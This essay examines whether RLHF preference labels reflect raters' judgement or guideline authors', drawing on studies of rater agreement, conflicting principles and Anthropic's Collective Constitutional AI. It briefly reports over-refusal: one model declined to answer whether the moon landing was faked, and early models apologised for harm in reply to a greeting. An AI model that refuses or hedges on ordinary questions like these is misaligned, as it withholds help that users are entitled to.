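Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, and Sparrow as evidence because whether the chatbot broke a rule such as "Do not offer financial advice" seems to be a question of fact. That seems only half right for Sparrow, since DeepMind decided that the chatbot shouldn't give financial advice. Coyne makes this same division for Constitutional AI, where the choice of principles extends the designers' judgement and the model that applies them supplies evidence about what the words mean. Coyne thinks instructions to human raters are typically too thin to extend the designers' judgement. That is certainly true of "avoid harmfulness", but Sparrow's 23 rules and Surge's 83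 pages are detailed enough.

### Crediting raters with the author's decision

Coyne calls a public description of a training process "misattribution" when it doesn't match how the process works. One example is a developer who has raters follow a "harmless first" rule and then reports their labels as what people prefer.

If the chatbot then doesn't give a direct answer to someone who needed one, the developer can blame the raters. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham. Some of the responsibility appears to pass to the raters, while the developer keeps control.

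Guideline authors who admit that they control the ratings, as OpenAI's researchers did, aren't misattributing them. Coyne even prefers extension for some questions, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk and extension makes clear who is responsible. He would let representatives of the public decide on political controversies and would want evidence from experts on medication doses.

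Pharmacists can supply evidence on whether the ibuprofen dose is safe, but their knowledge doesn't settle whether a chatbot should say so or refer the user to someone else. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for questions like these, and concedes that somebody still has to decide how to weigh the labels against each other.

### A test with two changes

An experiment could show whose judgement the labels follow. Start with one group of raters, one guideline and a fixed set of outputs, then make two changes separately:

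1. Replace the guideline with a rival one and keep the raters.
2. Replace the raters and keep the guideline.

If changing the guideline alters many labels and changing the raters alters few, the guideline's authors are the evaluator on those outputs. If the result is the opposite, the raters are. Repeating the task with the same guideline and raters shows how many labels would have changed anyway.

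On the 40 contested pairs from the earlier example, switching the rule from "harmless first" to "helpful first" changes a rater's label with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Keeping the rule and replacing the rater changes the label with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. With no rule, replacing the rater changes 48% of labels. Neither change affects the labels on the 60 clear pairs, so researchers should report contested pairs separately.

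Developers who publish raw agreement have already published part of this test. If two raters from the same pool agree on 72.6% of comparisons, replacing one with the other changes 27.4% of labels. The other part needs a second guideline, and results for it are scarce:

| Raters and task | Guideline changes | Raters change |
|---|---|---|
| People labelling hate speech with detailed guidelines | No rival guideline tested | 6% of labels change |
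| People comparing InstructGPT outputs | Not measured | 27% of labels change |
| People rating media bias on a six-point scale | Averages move by up to 0.2 to 0.8 points | Two people differ by 1.36 points |
| AI models grading with medical rubrics | Preference between two chatbots reverses | 3% to 5% of verdicts on criteria change |
| AI models applying OpenAI's Model Spec | Not measured | 23% to 32% of verdicts change |

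The figures for replaced raters describe people from the same pool, or models from rival companies. A replacement from another country might change the results more. Results can differ even between similar pools, according to *Who and What?* (2026), which compared annotators with similar backgrounds who had the same texts and guidelines. Only about half of the effects it found, such as links between annotators' traits and their labels, appeared in both of its analyses.

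The media bias experiment comes closest to running both halves of the test on people. Changing the definition of linguistic bias moved the average rating by 0.8 points, while Wessel and colleagues put the effects of participants' politics and attitudes to gender within 0.10 points. A 0.10-point effect is tiny if it covers the whole range of political views. If it is the effect of one step on the study's eight-point political scale, people at the two ends could still differ by 0.7 points. Changing the definition of political bias moved the average by only 0.19 points.

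The definition of linguistic bias probably had the larger systematic effect, but each article's rating still depended heavily on who read it. A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so raters' individual quirks partly cancel out, while the guideline's consistent effect remains. This gives the guideline's authors more influence over the reward model, even when agreement among raters is mediocre.

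Guideline authors seem to have more influence over AI raters when they write more detailed instructions, since replacing the grader changed far fewer verdicts under detailed rubrics than under the Model Spec. Definitions also shifted AI ratings of media bias roughly 1.3 to 4 times as much as they shifted people's ratings, so a developer who switches to AI raters probably gives guideline authors more influence.

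No study has yet directly tested how people judge chatbot answers under opposing guidelines. OpenAI's raters worked under opposite priorities in training and evaluation, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't compare labels for the same outputs under both. The experiment would not be large, since two guidelines, two groups of ten people and 200 contested pairs make 8,000 labels.

### What a guideline leaves open

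No guideline ranks every possible pair of answers, and whoever judges the remaining pairs has some power over the result. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this power "discretion" and tried to measure it. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and avoiding racism and sexism, and had GPT-4o decide which of two answers better followed each one, or whether neither did. Every pair then fell into one of three groups:

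- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** two principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

In the ibuprofen pair, the principle of being helpful would conflict with the principle of referring people to experts. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. Even when the principles agreed on an answer, the human raters had chosen the other one in 28.9% of Anthropic's pairs and 14.4% of PKU's.

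Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as misreading or ignoring the text. Both descriptions are unfair to the raters, who had not worked from these 21 principles, which the researchers applied afterwards. GPT-4o's reading is also open to dispute, because on Anthropic's pairs DeepSeek-V3 went against GPT-4o's consensus 15.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.3%.

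The study therefore can't show how faithfully raters follow a guideline they have been given, but it shows that a list of principles with no order of priority leaves many decisions to the rater. More detail won't remove all of those decisions. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would create more conflicts and that narrowing the principles would leave more pairs of responses that none of them covers.

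A developer could also use their method to find out who decides when principles conflict. They estimated a weight *w* for each principle from the raters' choices, much as chess ratings are estimated from games, so that a rater sides with principle *a* over principle *b* with probability σ(*w*ₐ − *w*ᵦ). In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty usually won and being helpful usually lost, though no principle won every time. The developer could compare this kind of ranking with its own priority order. If the ranking matches that order only after the developer adds it to the guideline, the guideline's authors are probably deciding the conflicts.

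Raters who fill gaps in the guidelines aren't always independent, either, as InstructGPT's screening test and chat room showed. Many raters would welcome guidance from the guideline authors. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites research in which over two-thirds of annotators thought that knowing the purpose of a task would help them. Each time guideline authors answer a rater's question, they make another decision that the rater would otherwise have made.

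Even control over the labels doesn't guarantee control over the chatbot. Reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data ranked 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. For two small language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 44% and 71%. The researchers measured the language models' priorities by asking them to compare answers. Small models may do this badly, so the answers they write could be closer to the raters' priorities than their comparisons were.

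### Raters with no settled preference

A guideline can't displace a preference that the rater never had. Ghafouri and colleagues found many signs of such missing preferences in two datasets. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0. Most ratings were steadier. When the same person rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

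The inconsistency also affected majority verdicts on harm. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. In simulated panels of five, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority labels. According to an appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Since removing either half flipped labels, some of these prompts were probably close calls.

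Part of the link between consistency and strictness may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who drops inconsistent raters to improve quality may therefore also get a stricter chatbot, much as they would by adding a line to the guideline about putting harmlessness first. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

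The claim that guideline authors replace raters as the evaluator is stronger when raters have no view on a question, because the authors' judgement is then the only settled one behind the label.

### When authors follow someone else

A guideline author may be trying to record what physicians recommend or what the public wants. Coyne treats this as an exception to the rule that extension and evidence are incompatible. If the designers want to match community standards, raters who match those standards are also doing what the designers want. The developer should then choose raters for their knowledge of the community rather than their agreement with the staff.

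How guideline authors respond to contrary evidence would show whether they are following users' preferences. Suppose they favor the pharmacist answer because "users want caution", and a good survey finds that 70% of users want the direct answer. Authors who are following users' preferences will change the rule. If they keep it, they may have good reasons, but they are applying their own standard.

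Another defence of written principles, from *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is that the public can debate them more easily than crowdworkers' opaque choices. That holds only for principles the public can read, and 47% of the papers examined in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* gave no information about their raters' instructions.

Publishing guidelines doesn't give outsiders a say in them, either. Belshaw, who writes the blog *Open Thinkering*, distinguishes open licensing, which lets anyone read and reuse Anthropic's constitution, from open governance, which would let outsiders help write it and hold Anthropic to account. Anthropic chose the experts it consulted and decided which values mattered most, and it still decides whether to change a rule that critics dispute.

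### Letting the public write the principles

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask members of the public to propose principles for a model's constitution and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's post about the project, acknowledges the "outsized role" of developers in choosing a model's values: "we wrote the constitution ourselves".

The 1,002 participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) were US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted confused or off-topic statements. On Polis, an online discussion platform, participants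 voted on each other's statements and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers turned the statements into a constitution in four steps:

1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant and unworkable statements, which left 275.
2. Polis's method sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement's score was the estimated probability of agreement in one group multiplied by the probability in the other.
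3. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

The third step set the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would just miss it, with a score of 0.72. A statement needed substantial support in both groups, so a majority drawn mostly from the larger group wasn't enough, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule.

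Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same, including the prompts and the human feedback on helpfulness. This carried the first half of the two-change test through to a finished system. The constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. People found the two models about equally helpful and harmless, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

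Changing who wrote the constitution changed some of the model's behaviour, though not dramatically. Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. Anthropic thought it was probably a mistake to use the same prompts for both models, since some of the public's principles may not have applied to those prompts. Different prompts might have revealed larger differences.

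Coyne sees the AI rater in this project as extending the judgement of a representative public rather than that of the designers. But the organisers still decided who counted as the public, which 21 example statements participants saw first, what to remove and how to word the result. Early versions of the models also answered "hey" by apologising for harmful earlier responses, so Anthropic's researchers reduced the weight of the harmlessness data, without a vote by participants, until the balance seemed right.

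The scoring method also left out many of the contested choices. Participants split over whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, or individual liberty before collective welfare, so neither statement entered the constitution. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the trade-offs between them to the model. If one principle favours the direct ibuprofen answer and another favours the pharmacist answer, the public's principles don't determine which answer the model should give.

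The researchers suggest that future participants could judge particular cases as well as general principles. Participants could then choose between the two ibuprofen answers themselves. For that choice to have authority in Coyne's sense, the developer would have to agree, before seeing the result, to follow it.
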